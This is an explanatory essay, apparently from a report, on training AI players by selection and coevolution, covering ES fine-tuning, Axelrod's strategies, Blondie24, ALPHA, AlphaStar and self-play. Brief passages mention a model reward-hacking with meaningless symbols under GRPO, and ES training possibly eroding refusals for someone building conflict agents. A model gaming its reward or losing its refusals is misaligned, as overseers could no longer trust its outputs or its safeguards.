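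Ba and colleagues suggest that variety in the population helps. If one altered model solves a problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, trying each once solves it 91 percent of the time. Trying a single model twice, if it is right half the time, solves it only 75 percent of the time. But ES discards the altered models after each step, so their variety helps only if the updated model keeps some of it. The proof depends on this assumption, and the measured results suggest that it often holds.

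Coverage is more valuable when failure has less serious consequences. A hacking agent that can test a hundred possible attacks in private needs only one that works, while a pilot in a dogfight cannot make that many attempts.

### What the models forget

Abdi and colleagues also found that ES can damage skills a model already has. They trained a small Qwen model on Countdown while testing it on HellaSwag, a set of common-sense questions. The model trained with ES made nearly all its gains on Countdown in the first 200 steps, but its HellaSwag score kept falling after that, eventually to about 10 percent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO.

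Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in sequence. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under ES and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO. But its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

They trace the forgetting to the random wandering of ES in directions that do not affect the task. With a step size of $\alpha$, $d$ weights, $T$ steps and $N$ trials per step, the expected squared length of that wandering is

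$$\frac{\alpha^2dT}{N}$$

For their model, with about 4 billion weights, a step size of 0.00075 and 30 trials per step, the formula gives a change of length 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400. The measured lengths were 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was wandering. GRPO reached similar accuracy with changes about a hundredth as long. Other skills may depend on the weights that this wandering changes. The wandering also continues after the model stops improving, which fits what Abdi and colleagues saw. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, stopping at 100 steps instead of 300 avoided the sharpest losses on earlier tasks.

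Ba and colleagues disagree that large changes necessarily cause forgetting. They found that the gains came from a small share of the changes, the larger ones, and that other skills largely survived with suitable settings. They blame the earlier results on overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small number of examples. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 training examples per task.

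Hayes and colleagues' finding that ES loses fewer problems than reinforcement learning does not contradict this evidence, because they trained and tested on mathematics, and a model can keep its range within one subject while getting worse at others. Models also learn in earlier training to refuse to help with attacks, and neither HellaSwag nor MMLU measures whether a model still refuses after ES. Someone using selection to specialise a model for conflict might not mind if it stopped refusing.

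Models trained with ES may be less likely to exploit a flawed reward than models trained with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers without checking whether they were correct. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model. With ES, it did not do this even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that a trick that works only with very particular weights scores badly when ES adds noise to those weights. However, they used only two training questions, so the result is weak evidence that ES resists such tricks in general.

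### Why thirty trials are enough

One reason is the low effective dimension described in the last section. Another is that a pretrained model already gets some answers right, so small changes to its weights produce different scores. Most randomly altered copies of an untrained network would fail every puzzle, leaving no differences in score to select on. Ba and colleagues found that larger pretrained models need even fewer trials per step.

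Training a language model from scratch by selection takes far more computation than fine-tuning one. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a very small language model, with six layers, from random weights. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, and the smallest did much worse than the larger ones. With the largest population, the model slightly outperformed one trained with gradients, at 3.40 bits of error per character against 3.58, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two models also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

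Selection requires many attempts at a task even when it tests only about thirty altered models per step. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments on school-level problems, each of 32 altered models answered 512 questions per step, which makes about 8 million answers over 500 steps. If each answer were instead a war game lasting hundreds of moves, the same schedule would require a great deal of computation.

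In these experiments, selection adjusted abilities that the models had already learned through gradient-based pretraining. None of the experiments evolved a capable language model from random weights.

Model merging depends on earlier gradient training in the same way. It recombines the weights of finished models instead of adding noise, for example by taking 70 percent of each weight from one model and 30 percent from another. An evolutionary search tries different proportions, often separately for each layer, and keeps the mixtures that score best. In one project that Qiu and colleagues cite, published in 2025, Takuya Akiba and others at the company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with models specialised in mathematics. The merged model solved mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of the original models.

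Models tuned from the same original tend to keep their skills in the same places, so mixing their weights is less likely to break them than mixing those of unrelated networks. Hoy and colleagues mixed their ES-trained and GRPO-trained models in several proportions and found no sharp drop in accuracy. Some mixtures did better than either parent. A breeder with several specialised versions of one model might therefore be able to combine their skills with little computation.

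### Selection without an opponent

The language-model experiments described here used puzzles, mathematics, chemistry, reading comprehension and short-answer tasks. None involved an opponent who adapts or rewarded a model for beating anyone. Sarkar and colleagues come closest, having tuned a model of financial markets into a high-frequency trading agent by scoring it on profit. They also tested EGGROLL on small networks in multi-agent settings, and suggest that it could train systems of language models to interact with other agents.

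A breeder could replace a mathematics score with a win rate without changing the method, but would probably need many more trials, because a win is a less reliable sign of skill than a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

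## What tactics has selection produced without gradient training?

Four projects between 1987 and 2016 evolved players for games of conflict without gradient training. They are a better test of what selection can do alone than the language-model experiments, which started from models that already had the relevant skills. The designers still supplied a lot, including the rules, the simulator and sometimes the tactics, so clever moves did not always come from selection.

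### A strategy written as seventy letters

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1987), in *Evolving New Strategies*, bred strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting in any single round, but two players who meet many times do better if they can keep cooperating.

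Axelrod had already run two computer tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 14 entries in the first and 62 in the second. Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. He wanted to know whether selection could produce a strategy as good.

To breed strategies, Axelrod wrote each one as a string that could mutate and mix with others. Each strategy was a set of fixed responses to the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a strategy needs one letter for each, C for cooperate or D for defect. Six more letters describe three imaginary rounds before the game, which the strategy uses to choose its opening moves. That makes 70 letters and about 10<sup>21</sup> possible strings.

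Suppose we list the 64 histories so that the latest round changes fastest, in the order "both cooperated", "only the opponent defected", "only the player defected" and "both defected". Tit for Tat copies the opponent's last move, so its string is CD repeated. Changing the second letter to C makes the strategy slightly more forgiving, because it then overlooks one defection after two rounds of mutual cooperation. Crossover cuts two parent strings at the same point and swaps the ends, while mutation flips a letter.

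Each generation had 20 strategies, and the first 20 were random. Every strategy played 151 rounds against each of eight fixed opponents from the second tournament. Axelrod chose these eight because a strategy's scores against them accounted for 98 percent of the variation in tournament scores. Fitness was a weighted average of the eight scores. A strategy of average fitness mated once, one a standard deviation above average mated twice, and one a standard deviation below did not mate. Axelrod ran this for 50 generations and repeated the experiment 40 times.

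In most of Axelrod's 40 runs, the population did about as well as Tit for Tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit for Tat 95 percent of the time. But in 11 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for Tit for Tat. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes the second, then used the opponent's response to work out what kind of player it was. They kept exploiting one of the eight opponents and cooperated again with most of the others. None of the tournament entries could do this, and Axelrod had not expected selection to do much better than Tit for Tat.

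Selection found this tactic without anyone supplying it, but the tactic was very specialised. Axelrod warned that these strategies were probably not robust in other environments. If the opponents' numbers had depended on their own success, the exploited opponent would have become rarer, and the advantage of exploiting it would have shrunk.

Each run tested at most 1,000 strategies, which is surprisingly few. The search worked partly because many of the 64 histories rarely occur, so the letters for them hardly affect the score. The problem's effective dimension was therefore well below 70.

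The other 29 runs show how selection can get stuck. Once a population plays much like Tit for Tat, a mutant that defects on the first move does badly unless it already has responses that use what the defection reveals about the other player. Several letters have to change together, and the intermediate steps score worse. Crossover seems to have helped: 11 of 40 runs clearly beat Tit for Tat with it, compared with 5 of 40 when Axelrod gave each child only one parent. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

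In ten further runs, the strategies played one another instead of the eight fixed opponents. Cooperation fell at first because few strategies responded to it, and defecting was the best reply to the rest. After 10 or 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, and average scores rose again. Selecting for points therefore favoured defection or cooperation depending on which other strategies were in the population.

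Repeating the experiment exactly would now be difficult. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that the final code that ran the second tournament has not survived, although the strategies entered in it have.

### Blondie24, the draughts player

A table with one letter for every situation would be far too large for checkers. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise* (2001), Chellapilla and Fogel instead evolved neural networks to evaluate positions. Fogel later wrote a book about the resulting player, Blondie24.

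The player consists of a search program and a network. The search program looks several moves ahead, and the network gives each position that could follow a score between −1 and 1. The search program then picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming that the opponent also plays well. Selection shaped only the network's 5,046 weights and the value of a king compared with an ordinary piece.

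The population began with 15 random networks. In each generation, every network produced one child, a copy with random noise added to every weight. Each weight had its own noise size, which the child inherited with a random change of typically about 8 percent, so selection could tune the mutations along with the weights. Each of the 30 networks then played five games against randomly chosen opponents, plus any games in which it was chosen as an opponent, for an average of about ten. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −2, and the 15 networks with the most points survived.

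Chellapilla and Fogel ran this for 840 generations, or 126,000 games, over about six months. Choosing 15 of 30 networks each generation supplies at most about 27 bits, so the whole run supplied at most about 23,000 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

They then played 165 games against people on a gaming website, entering the moves that the best network chose without telling their opponents about the program. The network earned a rating of about 2046, which put it in the expert class, one level below master, and above 99.61 percent of the site's rated players. It won 84 of 115 games against players rated below 2000 and lost 11. Against players rated 2100 or higher, it won 3 of 25 games and lost 17.

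Chellapilla and Fogel published the moves of one of those three wins, against a player rated 2173. On the website brainwagon, a programmer working on his own position-scoring function pointed out that the human made a poor early move, which lost a piece almost immediately. The win is therefore weak evidence of brilliant play, though one game has little bearing on the rating, which is based on all 165.

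The title's claim that the program did not use human expertise is only partly right. The designers supplied the search program and made it search further ahead whenever a player was forced to jump. They also designed the network's first layer to process square sections of the board, and fed the difference between the two sides' pieces directly into the output, so even a random network's output roughly reflected who was winning. A program that searches eight half-moves ahead and counts pieces will beat a lot of people without any learning.

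To find out what the evolved weights added, Chellapilla and Fogel played the network against a program that only counted pieces. When both programs looked eight half-moves ahead, the network won 10 games, lost 1 and drew 3, although a third program had to play out most of the games to decide the winner. This suggests that evolution added about 400 rating points. When each side had two minutes per move, the simpler program could usually look two half-moves further than the network, which won 8 games, lost 2 and drew 4. If the programs were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in nine.

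The network had therefore probably learned something useful about where pieces should stand, but its designers could not say what. Human opponents sometimes called its moves "strange", which is not good evidence of new tactics because weak moves can also look strange. HPCwire (2000) reported that evolution had produced an expert player, "but not an infallible one". Chellapilla and Fogel acknowledged that the network could not compete with masters or with Chinook, the leading draughts program, rated 2814. Chinook relied on features that people had chosen and tuned, and on a database of every position with eight or fewer pieces.

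### Rules for an aircraft that could fly past the stall

New tactics are hard to find in draughts because people have played it for centuries. In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) chose a setting where pilots had much less experience. They bred rules for simulated combat at a high angle of attack, in which an aircraft's nose points well above the direction of flight. An ordinary fighter stalls and loses control if the angle is too steep.

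The aircraft was the X-31, an experimental fighter that could steer by redirecting its engine exhaust and so stay under control beyond the stall. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *April 29, 1993*, the X-31 made the first 180-degree post-stall turn, with a radius of only 475 feet. Such a turn could let a pilot point the nose at an opponent much sooner than usual, but it also slows the aircraft and leaves it vulnerable afterwards, so deciding when to use it is a tactical problem.

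Smith and colleagues used a learning classifier system, which breeds if-then rules. A simple version might use three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, to record in order whether the opponent is ahead, whether it is close, and whether the player's own aircraft is slow. A rule with the condition 11# applies whenever the opponent is ahead and close, because # matches either digit. Its action might be to pull the nose up hard.

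In a typical system of this kind, the rules that match the situation compete to choose the action, and rules earn credit when the outcome is good. A genetic algorithm then copies and recombines the more successful rules. The population consisted of individual rules, not complete pilots. A manoeuvre takes several rules in sequence, so a good rule may be useless without the others, and it is difficult to divide the credit among them.

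Brownlee, in *Learning Classifier System*, classes the method as both an evolutionary algorithm and a form of reinforcement learning, so the X-31 work combines selection with reinforcement learning. The learning does not need gradients, but it assigns credit to individual rules, whereas Blondie24's evolutionary process scored whole networks.

The system produced several new manoeuvres for one-against-one combat, which test pilots evaluated and approved. This is better evidence of novelty than strange moves in draughts, because people with relevant experience judged the results. However, a manoeuvre that looks sound to a test pilot may still fail against an opponent who has learned to expect it. Smith and colleagues began to address this by letting both sides learn.

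Selection could combine only the measurements and actions that the designers had provided, and the simulator determined which combinations worked. The newness of the aircraft also helped, because a search is much more likely to surprise experts who have had only a few years to explore the same possibilities.

### ALPHA and the retired colonel

The best-known claim that evolved AI can beat a human in air combat concerns ALPHA, a program that controls a group of simulated fighters. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) introduced it as a training opponent for pilots. Psibernetix built it in partnership with the US Air Force Research Laboratory.

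ALPHA makes most of its complex decisions with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. An aircraft 30 miles away might count as 70 percent "far" and 30 percent "near", and the program blends the rules for each in those proportions. The number of rules grows very quickly as measurements are added. With six measurements and three categories for each, a complete set needs 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 rules. To reduce this number, ALPHA uses a tree of smaller systems that pass their answers from one to the next. If each system combined two inputs, five of them could handle the six measurements with 45 rules. Splitting up the problem makes it much easier to search, but can miss cases where several measurements matter together.

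The breeding program adjusted the rules, the boundaries of categories such as "far", and other settings such as formations. It tested each variant in its own copy of the simulator. The variants first fought an older Air Force program and later fixed versions of ALPHA. Ernest and Cohen do not give the population size or the number of generations, but say that a cheap desktop computer was enough.

Scoring only hits, misses and losses would have given a safe win and a narrow escape the same credit. The designers therefore also subtracted points throughout the mission according to how threatened each aircraft was. Variants that won from safe positions scored higher, so the resulting cautious style comes in large part from the designers' scoring choices.

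In the published scenario, ALPHA commands four red aircraft against two blue ones. The blue side has longer-range missiles and support from a radar aircraft. In one of ALPHA's tactics, a pincer, two red aircraft approach a target from opposite sides. One fires a missile that is unlikely to hit but forces the target to turn away, towards the other attacker, which then fires two missiles to kill. The other two red aircraft wait behind in case the attack fails.

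The pincer shows good coordination, but it is a very old idea, and Ernest and Cohen do not say whether selection found it. They credit ALPHA's performance to breeding, lessons from expert fighter pilots and adjustments after early tests against people. The first version did about as well as a blue version of itself, but both sides often suffered heavy losses. Psibernetix then worked with Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, to develop tactics for the red side. The revised version destroyed the blue side with few or no losses. Nobody tested how well ALPHA would have done without those tactics, so we cannot isolate selection's contribution.

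Lee also evaluated ALPHA. He easily beat the older Air Force program, but in repeated attempts against ALPHA he never shot down an aircraft, and ALPHA shot him down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen. Lee had relevant experience as an air battle manager (someone who directs fighters in combat) and as an instructor in enemy tactics, and he had flown in several fighters. But he was not an independent evaluator, because he had helped develop the tactics he was testing and is one of the paper's six authors.

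Ernest and Cohen call their results preliminary and leave the formal ones to later publications. They do not report how many times Lee flew, and the scenario gave ALPHA twice as many aircraft. ALPHA could also update its plan every 6.5 milliseconds, while a person takes at least 150 milliseconds to react to what they see. That speed comes from running simple rules on a fast processor, so a hand-written program could have it too.

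Press reports made the result sound more general. WVXU, a Cincinnati radio station, reported that ALPHA had "beaten the Air Force", although it also quoted Ernest calling ALPHA a controller for "a very specific problem". Design Engineering wrote that ALPHA had beaten Lee and other experts, but also listed Lee among the people who contributed technology and research.

### How gradient-trained players compare

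These four projects show that selection can find new tactics in narrow contests with a good simulator and a clear score. Axelrod's first-move defectors are the strongest evidence, followed by the X-31 manoeuvres. None of the projects ran a gradient-trained player on the same problem with comparable resources, so they don't show that gradient training would have missed those tactics. They also don't show that an evolved player could use its skills in another setting.

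In draughts, gradient training reached a higher level than Blondie24 at about the same time. In 2001, Chinook's developers used temporal-difference learning, which moves the score of each position closer to the scores of the positions that follow it. Chinook played as well with the resulting weights as with those they had tuned by hand over about five years. The comparison with Blondie24 is unfair because Chinook had human-chosen features and a much stronger search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a closer match. Like Blondie24, it started with random weights and the rules of the game, but it was not given a piece count. It learned by gradient training on games against itself and beat the leading programs in chess, Go and shogi, but it used thousands of specialised processors, whereas Blondie24 had used an ordinary computer.

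Gradient training has also gone further in air combat. Aerospace America reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights in 2020, and that AI later flew a real aircraft, the X-62, in test flights against F-16s with human pilots. These projects had far more money and computing power than the earlier ones, so their results don't prove that selection could not have done the same.

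Simulated practice has become much faster since Blondie24, which needed six months to play 126,000 games. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes a project in which AI agents learned to evade missiles over billions of simulated missions in a matter of hours. Selection benefits from faster trials at least as much as gradient training does, because it usually needs more of them. But extra trials help only if the simulator is accurate, and accuracy is much harder to achieve for a war or a negotiation than for a game of draughts.

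## How do populations of competing players improve without going in circles?

Once every variant of a player beats every opponent in a fixed set, all the variants have the same score and selection can no longer favour the better ones. Coevolution avoids this by measuring each variant's fitness against opponents that are also evolving. If both sides improve at the same pace, wins and losses stay about equally likely, which is when each game provides the most information.

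### Hillis's sorting networks and their parasites

Coevolution had an early success on a problem that doesn't involve combat. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, bred sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that put numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. For 16 numbers, a short list is hard to find. In 1962, two researchers published a method that needed 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others reduced the number to 63, then 62, and by 1969 to 60.

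Hillis bred populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations. He scored each network on the share of test lists it sorted correctly, kept the better half and produced the next generation by crossover and occasional mutation. The best network this produced needed 65 comparisons. The population tended to settle on a few imperfect designs that any small change made worse. The tests also soon became too easy, because almost every network passed most of them.

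He then bred the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and its fitness was the number of those lists that a nearby network failed to sort. If a flawed design became common, parasites that exposed the flaw spread, and the design lost its advantage. Populations with fixed tests got stuck after a few hundred generations, while those with evolving tests were still changing after tens of thousands. The best network needed 61 comparisons. Each generation also took less computation, because a few hard tests revealed more than many easy ones.

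The result still used one more comparison than the best human design, and Hillis had copied the networks' first 32 comparisons from a pattern common to the best known designs. Both versions of the experiment had this head start, so it does not explain the improvement from 65 comparisons to 61.

Sorting networks can also be judged by a standard outside the competition. A network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any list of 16 numbers, so a finished network can be checked by testing it on all 65,536 such lists of zeros and ones. Games of conflict rarely have such a standard, and without one it is hard to tell whether players are improving or only changing.

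### Why rock-paper-scissors goes in circles

Coevolution rewards whatever beats the current opponents. This leads to better players if the game is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives rock-paper-scissors as the classic game without this property.

Suppose half of a population always plays rock, 30 percent always plays paper and 20 percent always plays scissors. A win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rock beats the 20 percent who play scissors and loses to the 30 percent who play paper, so its fitness is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Paper's fitness is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and that of scissors is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The replicator equation, a standard model of selection, gives the rate at which each share changes:

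$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$, $f_i$ is its fitness and $\bar f$ is the average fitness, which is zero because every win is another player's loss. Rock therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, paper at +0.09 and scissors at −0.04. As paper spreads, scissors wins more often and starts to grow, which later causes rock to grow again.

The shares never settle down, because the three fitnesses add up to zero: $(S-P)+(R-S)+(P-R)=0$, where $R$, $P$ and $S$ are the shares. Each fitness is the growth rate of the logarithm of a share, so the sum of the logarithms stays constant, and so does the product of the shares. The product starts at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. It would be about 0.037 if the shares were equal and zero if any strategy died out, so the population can never reach either state. It circles forever, with each share swinging between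 about 18 and 52 percent.

Breeding in separate generations is less stable. If we multiply each share by 1 plus its fitness, the shares become 45, 39 and 16 percent, and their product falls to 0.028. The population spirals outward, and after six generations scissors has 53 percent and rock only 6. In a small population, rock could then disappear by chance, and scissors would take over until a mutation brought back rock, which would replace it.

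The new generation of 45, 39 and 16 percent scores an average of +0.04 against its parents, and every later generation also scores above zero against its own parents. A breeder who tested each generation only against the previous one would see steady progress, although no strategy had improved.

Gradient training has the same problem. A network that trains against a copy of itself playing rock learns to play paper, and then has to learn scissors to beat a copy that plays paper.

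### Forgetting and mismatched opponents

Even in a game with real skills to learn, players can go round in circles if they forget those skills. Suppose early attacks win a war game until every player learns to defend against them. Players then stop attacking early, so selection no longer removes mutations that weaken the defence, and these accumulate until an early attack works again. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of agents for the video game Dota 2, calls this "strategy collapse". It explains that an agent may need only a narrow set of strategies to beat its latest version, and so forget how to play against other opponents.

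Opponents can also be too strong or too weak for a population to learn from, a problem known as disengagement. If a parasite's tests defeat all 20 sorting networks in a population, the networks get equal scores, as they would if they had all passed. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making parasites less virulent by giving them the most credit for defeating some of their hosts but not all. A test that 10 of the 20 networks fail separates the better half from the worse. Reducing virulence helped in a simple model, and results with sorting networks suggested that it could help in practical problems too.

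### Archives, mixtures and exploiters

The simplest protection against forgetting is to store past champions and keep playing against them. Digital Red Queen, in which a language model writes the competing programs, also makes new programs fight their predecessors. But an archive is only as varied as the players added to it, and as it grows, players spend more of their games on opponents they can no longer learn from.

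Fictitious self-play trains each new player against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

The circling population never reaches the equilibrium, but its average over a full circle equals it, which is why its history is useful. Rock's share ends the circle where it started, so its average fitness over the circle must have been zero. Since rock's fitness is the share of scissors minus the share of paper, those two must have had the same average share. The same reasoning applies to the other strategies, so all three average one third. A developer who keeps only the latest player loses this average.

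Another remedy is to train exploiters, whose only objective is to beat a particular player or group of players. An exploiter may lose to all other players, but it reveals a weakness that its target can then learn to fix.

Developers often combine these methods. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a pool of strong players, a store of its own past versions, and simple players deliberately designed to be too aggressive or too cautious. Playing its past versions exposes the agent to mistakes that the designers did not think to build into the simple players. The agent learns through gradient updates.

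### AlphaStar's league

The best-known league is the one DeepMind built for AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The game has three races, each with its own units, and about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, then used reinforcement learning to improve them through games against one another.

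The league had twelve agents in training at any time. Three main agents, one for each race, were the players DeepMind wanted to perfect. Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. Six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. All twelve regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

A main agent played 35 percent of its games against current main agents and 50 percent against past players of every kind. The other 15 percent went to past main exploiters and to old main agents it could no longer beat, if there were any. When agent $A$ chose among past players, the probability of picking opponent $B$ was

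$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_C f(P[A\text{ beats }C])}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates $C$. The usual choice was $f(x)=(1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that $A$ often loses to. With $p=2$ and three opponents that $A$ beats 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time, it would play them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. An opponent it always beat would never appear.

Struggling agents used $f(x)=x(1-x)$ instead, which favours even matches. The same three opponents would then get 18, 50 and 32 percent of the games. Main exploiters used this formula for some of their games when they were winning less than 20 percent of games against the main agents. This protected them from disengagement.

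A main exploiter joined the league once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or when it reached a time limit. Its weights were then reset to those of the original agent trained to imitate humans, so that it could look for a different weakness. League exploiters had a 25 percent chance of such a reset, and main agents were never reset.

AlphaStar won 61 of its last 90 blind games on the official server and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players. It played under changing, anonymous accounts, so these results do not show how it would have done against opponents who could study it.

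Vinyals and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, using one map, one race and far less training. The table shows how the choice of opponents affected main agents without exploiters. The right-hand column is the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions (%) |
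|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69 |
| Past players, hardest favoured | 1,273 | 70 |
| Current agents only | 1,519 | 46 |
| Half current, half hardest past | 1,540 | 71 |

Playing only against current agents caused much more forgetting but produced nearly the highest rating, so the ratings alone give little reason to keep an archive.

Adding main exploiters to the best of these arrangements raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of each league's overall resistance to exploitation rose from 6 to 35 and then 62 percent. However, the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, which may have favoured agents that had trained against exploiters. Exploiters also used three-quarters of the processors in the full league, because they made up nine of the twelve agents in training and each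 agent had the same number.

Data from human games made a much larger difference. Without it, the agent reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" computer player. The agent did not learn how to play StarCraft through competition alone in the training time available.

Most of the rock-paper-scissors behaviour came from the exploiters. Across the whole league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles in which A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, but only about 200 involved main agents alone. The main agents learned from all the exploiters, and newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

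The method is hard to reproduce on a smaller budget. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt in which a full-length training period for the exploiters would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved.

AlphaStar's league is a population, but it hardly uses selection. It does not copy the best players over the worst, and it keeps even bad players in its archive. The population supplies opponents, and gradient training makes all the improvements to the weights.

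### Capture the flag

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents did use selection, alongside gradient training. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019). Teams of two tried to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, on maps that changed every game. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the game's points.

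Each game lasted five minutes, or 4,500 actions, so wins and losses were too infrequent for the agents to learn from. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent (sending them back to base). The sizes of these rewards were random at first. Gradient training adjusted the agent's network weights to earn more internal reward, and selection adjusted the internal rewards so that agents won more games.

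In the selection step, called population-based training, the program periodically compared an agent with another member of the population and used their ratings to estimate each one's chance of winning. If the stronger agent's chance reached the 70 percent threshold, the weaker agent copied its weights, internal rewards and training settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5 percent chance of moving up or down by 20 percent. The agent played at least 1,000 games before selection could change it again, which allowed enough gradient training to tell whether the mutation had helped.

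Matchmaking kept the games close. An opponent that an agent would beat five times in six was about a seventh as likely to be chosen as an equally skilled one. Each agent played about 450,000 games. Early on, the agents' internal rewards put a lot of weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later, the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score both doubled, and the agents defended their base more.

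In a tournament with 40 experienced players, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of people. The agents reacted faster and aimed better, but they still won more often than people did when the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level.

To measure what the population contributed, Jaderberg and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their agent. In one test, the agents played an easier game without opponents, which none of them had trained on. An agent trained by self-play with the game's standard points collected an average of 9 flags per match. Training in a population raised this to 14, and evolving the internal rewards raised it to 23. A better network, with a memory and separate fast and slow parts, raised it to 37. Both uses of the population helped, but the network design added as many flags as the two combined.

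The comparison with self-play also has a weakness, because the population trained 30 networks instead of one and had its settings tuned during training. The gain from 9 to 14 could come from more varied opponents, better settings or more attempts. Selection's clearest contribution was to choose a few dozen numbers that gradients could not set directly and whose effect on winning appeared only after many games. Gradients handled the network's weights, which were far more numerous.

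The agents also had weaknesses that their win rate did not show. After practising for six hours against a pair of agents on one complicated map, two professional games testers could win consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time.

### Expert play without a league

Several systems have reached expert level with much simpler training setups. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against past versions. Each win against a past version lowered that version's score, so easy opponents appeared less often. It had no exploiters, yet it defeated a team of professionals and 99.4 percent of the people who played it online. The game was somewhat simplified, with only some of the usual characters.

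DeepNash, which DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, was designed to reach an equilibrium directly. Stratego players cannot see the ranks of their opponent's pieces, so bluffing is essential and a predictable player is easy to beat. DeepNash learned by self-play with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. Once its strategy stopped changing, that strategy became the new reference, and training repeated.

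In rock-paper-scissors, such a penalty turns the circle into an inward spiral. With equal shares as the reference, the penalty subtracts $0.5\ln(3x_i)$ from the fitness of each move, where $x_i$ is the move's share of the population. If the shares are 0.5 rock, 0.3 paper and 0.2 scissors, the fitnesses change from −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2 to about −0.30, +0.35 and +0.06. Rock, which is too common, shrinks faster, and scissors, which is too rare, begins to grow. The product of the shares now rises, and the population moves towards one third of each.

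*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who played against it, wrote that he had never seen a program come close to that level. In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program far stronger than the best human players, trained with self-play and search for a few thousand dollars.

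Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) got a similar result in another game of hidden armies and territory, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one network by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with a win or a loss as the only reward. The network ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. AlphaStar's league used about 600 times as many processor-days, though for a more complicated game and on different hardware.

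The players that Straka and colleagues found strongest used a running average of the network's recent weights. Averaging weights differs from mixing strategies, but it also keeps the final player from depending entirely on the latest changes. Most of these systems use an archive, an average or a penalty to keep them steady. None of them needed a population of learners or replaced losers with copies of winners.

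### The holes in superhuman Go programs

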